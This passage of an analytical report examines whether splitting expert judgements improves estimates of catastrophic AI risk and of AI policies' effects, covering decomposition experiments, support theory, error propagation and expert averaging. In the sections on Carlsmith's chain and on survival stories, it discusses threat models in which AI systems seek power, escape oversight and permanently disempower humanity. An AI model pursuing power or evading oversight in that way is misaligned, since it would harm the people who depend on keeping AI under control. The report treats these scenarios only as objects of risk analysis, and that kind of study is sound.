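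The lag also links this channel to development speed. A licence that delayed American frontier models by six months, without slowing foreign open-weight developers, could eliminate most or all of a lag of four to seven months. Attackers would get each capability at about the same time as before, but defenders would have little or no time to use it first. Security for model weights matters for a similar reason, because a thief gets the capability without any lag.

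External safeguards don't depend on the lag, since a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise. An analyst evaluating a release rule should now include the DNA rules in the baseline. If they already lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, keeping a model from the same attackers will prevent fewer catastrophes.

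## Whether splitting a judgement makes it more accurate

The estimates for misuse and the other channels rest on the assumption that experts who judge the parts separately get closer to the truth than experts who judge the whole at once. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s with questions whose answers they could look up. They call the method decomposition and usually score each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5.

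### Quantities with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher, not the Armstrong of the AI race model.) About half the students estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, which the researchers then combined. For the number of high-school dropouts in 1969, the parts were the American population, the percentage of Americans in education, the percentage of those students who were in high school, and the percentage of high-school students who dropped out.

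The students took the test in three groups. The table gives the range of the groups' median error ratios.

| Question | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American families | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 5.1–21.1 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 9.0–103.2 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 351–831 | 148–185 |

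Splitting did significantly better than direct estimation in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most on the questions students knew least about, and it prevented many of the wildest answers. On the tobacco question, 64 percent of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of split estimates. But the split estimates for the postcards were still very inaccurate, presumably because nobody knew how many cards a keen teenager would write.

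In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later reanalysed a 1988 study and found that the benefit of splitting came from questions that had very large answers and wide disagreement. On six such questions, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 99 and split ones by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement, splitting raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They then ran an experiment with 280 people and ten questions, seven of which appear here.

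| Question | Correct answer | Direct error | Split error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the United States in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| American presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
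| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting helped on five of the six questions with large answers and hurt on three of the four with small ones. The immigration question shows how splitting can hurt. One of its parts was the population of the United States, which the median participant misjudged by a factor of nearly two, and people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer. Multiplying such parts compounds their errors, so two parts that are each 20 percent too high give a product that is 44 percent too high.

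Splitting probably helps with very large numbers because people have little feel for them. MacGregor and Armstrong recall that a misprint once turned the contest's 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and that other papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

The participants also estimated how likely their answers were to be within 10 percent of the truth. Those who answered directly expected to be that close 38.9 percent of the time, but were that close only 10.9 percent of the time. For those who split the question, the figures were 32.6 percent and 9.0 percent. Splitting made people slightly less overconfident but no more likely to be that close. This matters for policy because a decision may depend on whether a licence lowers the risk from 11 percent to 9 percent or only to 10 percent.

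A study of whole probability distributions was more discouraging. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for a best guess and a range of possible values for each of several almanac quantities. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimate or on calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the truth falls within the ranges given. But it did reverse the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and the truth was often above a value they had given only a 1 percent chance of being exceeded. People who split the question tended to guess too high, and the values that surprised them tended to be at or below the bottom of their range. It made no difference whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts.

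According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in that study rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole, so ease is a poor test of whether to split a question. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. If Henrion and colleagues are right, greater confidence may not be enough. The review also suggests splitting the same quantity in several ways and reconciling the results, which would at least expose a bad split.

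None of these questions asked for the probability of an event. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* comes closer. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either by giving a probability directly or by working through a related event B:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

This has the same form as the rule for combining channels, with B in place of a channel value. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The study attributes the gain to a reduction in random error. For example, if B has a 50 percent chance and each conditional estimate is typically off by ten points in a random direction, their average is typically off by about seven. An analyst can reduce the same kind of error by averaging several experts' direct estimates, so the gain in accuracy isn't a strong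 reason to build a risk model.

### What the list of parts does to the answers

A risk model also determines which causes an expert thinks about. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. These diagrams, called fault trees, had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

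Some people saw a tree with several main branches missing. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have risen by the missing branches' full share, but they hardly noticed the omission. Experienced mechanics did better, but even they moved only about half of the missing share to "all other problems". The study also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

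In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't fully adjust for them. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates. People judge a category by the examples that come to mind, and a diagram doesn't remind them of causes it leaves out.

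In a channel estimate, the counterpart of "all other problems" is the question of how the policy would change risk if all four channels did not change. Experts will probably underestimate the size of this change, whether the missing effect is retaliation by a foreign government or a benefit nobody listed. The analyst could have a separate group list effects that fit no channel and show the list to the experts before they answer.

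Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Unpacking a description into specific cases usually increases its support. People think death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same.

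Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 4, which gives a catastrophe a probability of 20 percent. If the analyst unpacks the catastrophe into engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and loss of control, its support might rise to 1.5 and its probability to 27 percent. If she instead lists the ways things could go well, the support for "no catastrophe" might rise to 6, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 14 percent. Similarly, an expert who has just read a list of a licence's benefits will probably judge it more effective than one who has read a list of ways it could backfire.

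One objection is that participants may take a detailed description as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler ruled this out in one experiment by selecting the description at random. Each participant took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

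However, the effect doesn't always go in the same direction. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report cases in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more or less than 100 percent, which the original theory doesn't allow. An analyst therefore can't correct for unpacking with a standard discount. She can reduce the effect by asking how many of 1,000 similar futures would include a catastrophe, because *Support Theory* found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies.

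*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) describes a related bias towards the ignorance prior, which gives every listed category the same probability. Someone who divides 100 points among five categories tends towards 20 points for each. The MIT Delphi study's highest average probability of catastrophe, 21.5 percent, is close to an even split over its five levels of harm. That estimate may reflect what the panel believed, but the format could also have raised it. Giving half the panel a scale with more levels below catastrophe would show how much the format affects the answers.

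### Long chains of conditions

Listing an event's possible causes in more detail tends to raise its estimated probability when any one of them would be enough. When an event requires every condition to hold, adding detail can lower the estimate, because each new condition multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many conditions for an event, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a very small number that looks carefully reasoned.

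Part of the objection is about how people estimate conditional probabilities. The probability of the fourth condition should assume that the first three have already come true. If those three were surprising, the forecaster's view of the world was wrong, and she should revise her estimate of the fourth. People tend to use the probability that seems right today instead. They also hesitate to give any condition 95 or 99 percent, and they forget that the event might happen by another route. If six conditions each have a true conditional probability of 90 percent, all six hold 53 percent of the time, but a forecaster who puts each at 70 percent will estimate 12 percent.

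Yudkowsky's best-known example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, his chance of getting through all six was about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, and a candidate who had survived three of those stages was plainly stronger than Silver had assumed at the start. One such case can't show that splitting a forecast into stages usually fails, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

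The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the risk by 2070 using a chain of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps hold.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, act as agents and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
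| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's figures is about 5 percent. If every figure moved halfway to 100 percent, it would be 29 percent, so even a modest reluctance to give high probabilities could have a large effect. But two of the figures, 80 and 95 percent, are quite high and don't show such a reluctance. The two 40 percent figures lower the product most, and readers can dispute those directly.

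The chain is more vulnerable to the complaint that it leaves out routes to catastrophe. Its third step excludes cases where safe systems are only slightly harder to build, but a careless developer could still cause the same catastrophe in those cases. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky's objection implies that the estimate should rise, though Carlsmith could have raised it for other reasons.

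Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall estimates that ranged from below 0.001 percent to above 75 percent. Two people working through six steps would have to differ by an average factor of about 6.5 at each step to produce a gap that wide. A shared list of steps doesn't make people agree, but it can show where they disagree if they estimate each step. The spread doesn't show whether 5 percent was too low.

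### Chains of survival

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive AI. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If such systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity survives if any of the four happens, so the probability of destruction is the product of the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

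If each of the four survival stories has a 50 percent chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each story a 10 percent chance gets a 66 percent probability of destruction, and an optimist who gives each a 90 percent chance gets 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think such optimism is unreasonable because every survival story faces a serious difficulty of its own. A ban, for instance, would have to hold worldwide for thousands of years while many countries and companies had reasons to break it.

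They aim to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic can attack a story of destruction by calling one step speculative, but to be confident of survival, she must name a way of surviving and defend it. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 percent chance to keep the risk below 5 percent.

The arithmetic of the four survival stories is closer to Carlsmith's than their framing suggests. His first step roughly matches the failure of a technical plateau, his second the failure of a cultural plateau, his third and fourth together a failure of alignment, and his last two a failure of oversight. On that rough translation, his figures give the four stories chances of 35, 20, 74 and 62 percent, and multiplying their chances of failure still gives a 5 percent chance of disaster. Both methods multiply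 the conditions for disaster, so the multiple-stage fallacy would make both estimates too low. According to support theory, unpacking survival into four stories could lower the estimate of disaster further.

The conditional probabilities matter here too. A world that failed to agree on a ban, and then failed to align its AI, probably has weak oversight. If the four chances of success, each given the earlier failures, are 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent, the probability of destruction is 16.8 percent. Using 50 percent throughout would give 6.25 percent.

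How large a disagreement looks also depends on whether one compares probabilities of survival or of destruction. The optimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a 6,561-fold difference over survival, but the probabilities of survival are 99.99 and 34 percent, which differ by a factor of about three. They also give a range of roughly 24 to 81 percent for the probability of destruction if each story's chance is between 5 and 25 percent, although the lower end works out to 32 percent (0.75⁴).

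Survival stories can reveal policy effects that a list of dangers would miss. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. They infer that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to a licence before release. Suppose each of the four survival stories has a 50 percent chance of coming true if the others fail, so the risk that all four fail is 6.25 percent. If a licence raises the chance of effective oversight to 60 percent but lowers the chance of a ban to 40 percent, the risk falls only to 6 percent. The size of that trade-off is a guess, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban. But none of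 the questions in the four channels would prompt an expert to consider the trade-off.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI policy

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post on the research, says that forecasters have little evidence to support multiplying probabilities. It quotes a 2006 review which found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group's holistic ones. Two that did favoured splitting, but they asked people to extend a series of figures by judging its trend, its seasonal pattern or the effects of special events. The review also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people.

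One reader of the post replied that people who have to split a question also spend more time thinking about it, so even a favourable result might reflect the extra time. The post proposes an experiment that would deal with this by fixing the time at 20 minutes per question. Four forecasters would divide 70 yes-or-no questions among themselves and choose at random whether to split each one. This would take each forecaster less than six hours, but the experiment would probably be too small. If the squared error of a forecast has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.06. Someone who always answers 50 percent has an average squared error of only 0.25, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect.

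The superforecasters who worked through 16 combinations of events gave a higher average estimate of extinction risk afterwards than before. Support theory would predict a rise, but nobody can check which estimate was more accurate.

The experiments suggest that splitting a judgement makes it more accurate when the whole is very uncertain and the parts are better known. A policy's effect on catastrophic risk is clearly very uncertain, but some parts of the calculation are better known than others. An economist may well know more about how many developers would leave the market under a licence than about the licence's effect on human survival. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much one developer's departure would change the hazard. The evidence therefore gives some support to estimating the policy's effect on the channels separately, but very little to the belief that experts can estimate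 a risk model's exponents better than they can estimate the overall risk.

Even a single channel can be harder to estimate than it looks. The panel that forecast the results of the laboratory trial of novices overestimated the novices' success rate with AI models by a factor of about five, although the quantity was precisely defined and its members were chosen for their expertise or forecasting record.

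The experiments also tested estimates of a single quantity, whereas a policy estimate compares the risk with and without the policy. An expert can get the proportional reduction right even if their starting level is wrong. Splitting might therefore work better or worse for policy effects than it did for car accidents and tobacco.

Researchers could test part of this by randomly assigning experts to forecast a measurable result of a new rule either directly or in parts, with the same time allowed for both. The result could be how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, for example. Repeating the experiment over a few dozen rules would show whether splitting improves forecasts of what policies do to channels. The experiment couldn't test the step from the channels to a catastrophe.

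## How errors in the parts and in the model add up

Even if experts can estimate each channel more accurately than the overall risk, combining those estimates may give a less accurate answer than estimating the overall risk directly. A model that multiplies its inputs also multiplies their errors, and the error in the result depends on how many inputs there are, how accurate each one is, and whether their errors tend to go in the same direction.

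### Errors in a product

Suppose a model multiplies k estimates. Each estimate equals the true value times an error factor, and e is the natural logarithm of that factor, so e is zero for a perfect estimate. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithmic error of the product is e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k. Let each of these errors have standard deviation s, and let each pair have correlation r. The variance of a sum equals the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are k variances of s² and k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each with covariance r s², so

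variance of the product's error = k s² + k(k − 1) r s² = k s² [1 + (k − 1) r].

If s is 0.3 and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, an estimate is within a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, of the truth about two thirds of the time. The table shows how the errors combine when a model multiplies three such estimates.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the product's error | Factor within which the product falls two thirds of the time |
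|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 |

MacGregor and Armstrong consider negatively correlated errors desirable because they offset each other. In estimates of an AI policy's effects, errors seem more likely to be positively correlated. An expert who overestimates how strictly the regulator will enforce a licence will probably also overestimate the delay, the number of companies that leave and the increase in safety spending.

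If h is the standard deviation of a holistic estimate's logarithmic error, splitting gives a smaller error when

s < h / √(k [1 + (k − 1) r]).

To improve on a holistic estimate with h = 0.6, which is typically within a factor of 1.8, three independent parts must each have an error below 0.35. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.24 for three parts and 0.19 for four. The parts therefore have to be much easier to estimate than the whole. The same calculation shows whether to split a part again. Replacing an estimate that has an error of 0.3 with a product of two independent estimates helps only if each has an error below 0.21.

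The question about Argentine immigrants failed this test. Among people who estimated the number directly, the upper quartile was 10 times the lower. The estimates of each part were spread just as widely, and the upper quartile of their product was nearly 140 times the lower.

In the worked example, the exponents soften the errors in the channel estimates, because an exponent of 0.3 turns a 10 percent error into one of about 3 percent. If the estimates for development time, developers and safety investment each have an independent error of 0.3, the loss-of-control hazard has an error of

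0.3 × √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.21.

The policy's estimated benefit of 6.1 percentage points then has a two-thirds range of 3.4 to 8.4 points. If experts who are too optimistic about one channel tend to be too optimistic about the others, with a correlation of 0.5, the error rises to 0.30 and the range widens to 2.2 to 9.2 points. Both ranges are too narrow because they leave out error in the baseline hazards, the exponents and the misuse estimate.

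### Errors in probabilities and scores

Judgements can also be combined in ways other than multiplication. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) uses a psychometric measurement model, which separates a person's underlying judgement from random error in the answer. The paper derives how the random error of a combined probability depends on the characteristics of its parts. It also calculates the percentage by which splitting a judgement into parts changes the error, compared with answering directly.

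A simple case shows why the choice of parts matters. An expert estimates the probability of catastrophe by way of some event B, such as the passage of a foreign licensing law. She gives B a probability p, and gives catastrophe a probability a if B happens and b if it doesn't. If her errors are small and independent, with a standard deviation of σ for a and b and τ for p, then

variance of the combined probability ≈ p²σ² + (1 − p)²σ² + (a − b)²τ².

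Suppose p is 50 percent and every answer, including a direct one, has a typical error of ten percentage points. If a and b are 20 points apart, the combined estimate has an error of 7.3 points. If they are 90 points apart, the error is 11.4 points, which is larger than the error of a direct answer. Under these assumptions, splitting helps only if a and b are less than about 71 points apart. When an event almost settles the question, estimating its probability is nearly as hard as answering the original question.

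The gain also depends on the errors being independent. If an expert's estimates are ten points too pessimistic both for the case where B happens and for the case where it doesn't, the combined estimate will also be ten points too pessimistic. The accuracy gain in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* came from lower random error, which the theory allows for.

A weighted score is less sensitive to errors in its parts. If its k equal weights add up to one, the score is an average, and its error has variance s² [1 + (k − 1) r] / k, where s is the standard deviation of each part's error and r is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, adding parts always reduces the score's error. With a correlation of 0.5, two parts reduce it to 87 percent of s, and twelve parts only to 74 percent. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*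 (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) works out when such a score is more consistent than a holistic rating. *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder, 1992) measured the errors in people's ratings and found them consistent with the theoretical bounds. Splitting the ratings into attributes improved them, but the number of attributes made no significant difference.

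In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) found that adding attributes had some benefit, which diminished as more were added. Participants rated six hypothetical jobs in two sessions two weeks apart, using four levels of detail that ranged from one overall rating to twelve specific attributes. Their scores changed less between sessions when they used more attributes. But the correlation between the two sets of scores didn't improve significantly, and Cho concluded that splitting a judgment into attributes may not make people more consistent in how they rank the options. This is disappointing for a legislator choosing between two bills, who needs a reliable ranking.

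This theory covers random error, which scatters answers, but not bias, which shifts them in one direction. When MacGregor and Armstrong asked for the number of American car accidents a year, the middle half of direct answers ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million. Splitting the question into parts widened that range to between 1.2 million and 63 million, but it then included the true figure of 24.1 million. Close agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right, whether the estimate is holistic or for a single channel.

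### Four sources of error

An estimate by channel can go wrong in four ways. Experts may misjudge the policy's effect on a channel, for example by expecting development time to rise by 25 percent when it will rise by 10. They may also misjudge how strongly the channel affects risk, which in the worked example means choosing the wrong exponent. The model may omit a channel or combine the channels by the wrong rule.

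Better elicitation can reduce errors in channel estimates and in the links from channels to risk, because experts supply both. Clearer questions remove misunderstandings, and a larger panel averages out some of the scatter in the answers. The improvement may be modest for the exponents, since nobody has much relevant experience. Asking the existing questions more carefully won't reveal an omitted channel, because none of them covers it. Even perfect answers can't correct an error in the rule for combining them, because whoever builds the model chooses that rule.

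The rule for combining effects can matter as much as the estimates themselves. The worked example multiplies the three effects on loss of control, which assumes that each keeps its proportional effect whatever the other two do. If extra time, fewer developers and more safety spending instead all guard against the same failure, so that only the strongest effect counts, the hazard is multiplied by 0.85, the effect of safety spending. The policy's benefit then falls from 6.1 to 3.6 points, with the same channel estimates and exponents.

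Mosleh and Bier (1992) warn in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that the number of parts and the way an analyst recombines them can significantly change an estimate. Cho cites earlier work in which Mosleh and Bier distinguish modelling errors from errors in assessing parameters, and argue that nobody can keep adding detail to a model without introducing errors. Jackson and colleagues report similar scepticism among the experts at their workshop. When evidence is sparse, a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy while its results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions.

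### An unmodelled response by a rival

The worked example assumed that the policy affects risk only through its four channels. Suppose a rival government responds to the policy by rushing its own AI programme, and this multiplies the loss-of-control hazard by 1.2. The loss-of-control hazard under the policy becomes 0.1395 × 1.2 = 0.1674. Adding the misuse hazard of 0.035 gives a total hazard of 0.2024, which corresponds to a probability of 18.3 percent. The policy then lowers the risk by 3.8 percentage points instead of 6.1.

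If the response multiplied the hazard by 1.54, the total would return to 0.25 and the policy would have no benefit. A stronger response would make the policy harmful.

An error in one of the listed channels would have to be very large to reduce the benefit as much as an omission can. An error in the safety investment estimate alone would cut the benefit to 3.8 points only if investment fell by 5 percent under the policy when experts had predicted a rise of 50 percent. An omission can matter more because it acts directly on the hazard, without an exponent to reduce its effect.

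A larger panel would make the problem harder to notice. If the analyst averaged the channel estimates of ten experts with independent errors, the two-thirds range around the 6.1-point benefit would shrink from 3.4–8.4 points to 5.3–6.9. The narrower range would no longer include the true value of 3.8.

Some omissions matter less to a policy comparison. Suppose the model omits a danger that adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard whether or not the policy passes. Both estimates of the probability of catastrophe are far too low, but the policy's benefit falls only from 6.1 to 5.5 points. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk because they cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. The estimated effect of a policy, however, could be too low or too high, because the missing channel could be a benefit, such as a foreign government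 copying the law, or a harm.

### Averaging experts part by part

Two experts estimate how much delay a policy would cause and how much each month of delay would reduce the hazard. The first thinks the policy would cause no delay, but that each month of delay would cut the hazard by 10 percent. The second thinks the policy would cause 12 months of delay, but that none of them would reduce the hazard. Both therefore predict that the policy would have no effect on the hazard.

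An analyst who averages the two experts' answers to each question gets a 6-month delay and a 5 percent reduction in the hazard for each month of delay. Adding the reductions gives a total of 6 × 5 = 30 percent, and compounding them gives 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. With the worked example's baseline hazard of 0.25, the compounded reduction would lower the probability of catastrophe from 22.1 to 16.8 percent, even though neither expert expects any reduction.

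The error arises because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages:

average of (months × value) = average months × average value + covariance of months and value.

Here the expert who gives the higher number of months also gives the lower value, so the covariance is −30 and cancels the apparent benefit. When the same expert gives the higher number for both, averaging each part separately understates the effect. If one expert predicts 6 months at 10 percent and another predicts no delay and no value, their own models give reductions of 47 and 0 percent, an average of 23. The averaged parts are 3 months at 5 percent, which gives only 14. Using medians wouldn't help, because the median of two answers is their average.

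The analyst should therefore run the whole model with each expert's own answers and combine only the results. Murray and colleagues did this for cyberattacks by drawing all the factors in each round from one expert. They also note that experts tend to report the most likely value of a quantity, and call it "statistically unsound" to combine such values directly across experts and factors. For example, suppose the natural logarithm of each of three independent quantities follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each quantity's most likely value is below its average, so the average of the product is 1.5 times the product of the three most likely values.

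Running each expert's model whole leaves out the possibility that each expert is right about a different question. Perhaps the first expert, a safety researcher, is right about the value of a month, and the second, a lawyer, is right about the delay. The policy would then cause a 12-month delay, with each month cutting the remaining hazard by 10 percent, for a total reduction of 72 percent. If the analyst thinks an expert's answer to one question gives no information about the other, she can give equal weight to all four pairings of their answers. Three pairings give no effect and the fourth gives a 72 percent reduction, so the average reduction is 18 percent.

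Whether to allow such pairings depends on the reasons behind the answers. The lawyer might expect a long delay because the regulator would hold up harmless products. The extra months would then do little good, and the two answers shouldn't be combined. So the analyst should run each expert's model first, then ask both experts whether the 72 percent case is realistic. On a panel where each specialist has estimated only one channel, there are no complete models to run, so each specialist needs to see the others' answers and say whether his own would still hold.

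### When the sign of a link is uncertain

The exponent on development time could be positive or negative. It is about −2 if extra time helps as much as a 12-month pause does with Gan's fitted yield, and +1 if every extra month only adds a month of danger. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under the two policies from the worked example. The first acts through all four channels and lengthens development by 25 percent. The second, the law that triples safety spending, lengthens it by about 7 percent.

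| Exponent on development time | Four-channel policy | Spending law |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| −0.5 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 0 | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| +1 | 20.5% | 17.2% |

When experts disagree about the sign of the exponent, they disagree about whether delay helps or hurts, so the policy that causes more delay has the more uncertain effect. If they agreed that the exponent was negative and disagreed only about its size, they would still agree that the longer delay was an advantage.

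Averaging the exponents before running the model hides this gamble. Suppose half the panel chooses −2 and half chooses +1. At the average of −0.5, the two policies tie at 16.0 percent. If the analyst instead runs the model at each exponent and averages the results, the risk is 16.6 percent under the four-channel policy and 16.1 percent under the spending law, which does slightly better because it depends less on the disputed link. The four-channel policy would have the lower risk only if the analyst put the chance of +1 below about 41 percent.

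Uncertainty about whether a channel raises or lowers risk matters less when the policies change that channel by the same amount. If both policies lengthened development by 25 percent, the spending law would have the lower risk at every exponent in the table. An analyst could therefore make a ranking more reliable by comparing versions of the bills that cause similar delays, although legislators may not have such versions to choose from.

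### What the remedies can repair

Sensitivity analysis varies an input across its plausible range to see how much the result changes. In the worked example, changing the exponent on development time from −2 to +1 moves the risk under the four-channel policy from 12.6 to 20.5 percent. Changing the exponent on the number of developers from −0.3 to 0.6 moves it only from 18.2 to 15.0 percent. Further work on the value of time would therefore be more useful than work on the number of developers. Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers.

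However, they caution that passing such checks doesn't show that a model represents the real world accurately. The analyst can vary only what the model contains, so the results would not reflect the rival's response, which the model omits. Varying one input at a time also misses cases where several inputs are wrong together. Finally, the analyst chooses the ranges by judgement. For example, an analyst who was sure that extra time greatly reduces risk might test only exponents from −2 to −1. The four-channel policy would rank first throughout that range, although it ranks second at 0 and at +1.

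Building several models helps show whether a result depends on the form of the model. If a policy ranks first both in a model that multiplies the effects and in one that counts only the strongest protection, its rank doesn't depend on that choice. Where the models disagree, the assumption behind the disagreement needs attention. Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with climate science and epidemiology, where researchers use Bayesian model averaging, a method that gives more weight to models with greater predictive skill. In weather forecasting, the method produces well-calibrated probabilities, but forecasters can score their models against the next day's weather. Researchers can't score AI risk models against past catastrophes in the same way, so the weights on those models would be another set of judgements.

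Agreement between models is also weak evidence if their builders overlook the same things. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the models has an error 74 percent as large as a single model's, and adding more models can't bring it below 71 percent. The errors of ten variations by one modeller are probably much more correlated. If all the variations leave out foreign governments, they can agree perfectly and still be wrong about the policy.

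Joint elicitation, which starts with any cause the channels share, stops the analyst from combining values that can't occur together. It also helps her work out how far to widen the range. For the three estimates at the start of this section, the typical factor becomes 2.1 instead of 1.7. But joint elicitation doesn't make the individual answers more accurate, and if everyone on the panel expects too much of the regulator, their joint answers will be consistently too optimistic. Modelling dependence can also introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, according to Jackson and colleagues.

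Comparing the model's answer with an expert's holistic estimate is the remedy most likely to reveal an omitted channel. If the model predicts a fall of 6.1 points and the expert estimates a fall of 3, asking her to explain the difference may prompt her to mention the rival government. The analyst should ask for her estimate before showing her the model's answer, which she might otherwise repeat.

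How much she would gain by averaging the two estimates depends on how correlated their errors are. On the logarithmic scale, the errors have standard deviations of 0.52 for the model and 0.73 for the holistic judgement. If they were independent, the error of the best weighted average would have a standard deviation of 0.42. But the same expert supplied both estimates, so the errors are probably correlated. At a correlation of about 0.7, averaging would not reduce the error, because the best weight on the holistic estimate is zero.

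Comparing the two figures also doesn't show which is right. If the expert hasn't thought of the rival either, the figures could match exactly and both be too high.

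## What an explicit model lets others check

If the analyst publishes the model, somebody else might think of the rival government even if neither the expert nor the analyst has. People usually call this transparency, but the word covers four benefits that don't always occur together. With an explicit model, readers can see where two people disagree, and an analyst can change one input without asking the whole panel to start again. Others can score some of the inputs, because those are forecasts that resolve within a year or two. A legislator can also see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

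### Finding the disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why thoughtful people differ so much about the danger. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on a question. In an earlier tournament, four months of discussion did little to change the minds of either specialists or superforecasters, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

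The new study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in AI or related fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in those fields, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these tasks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

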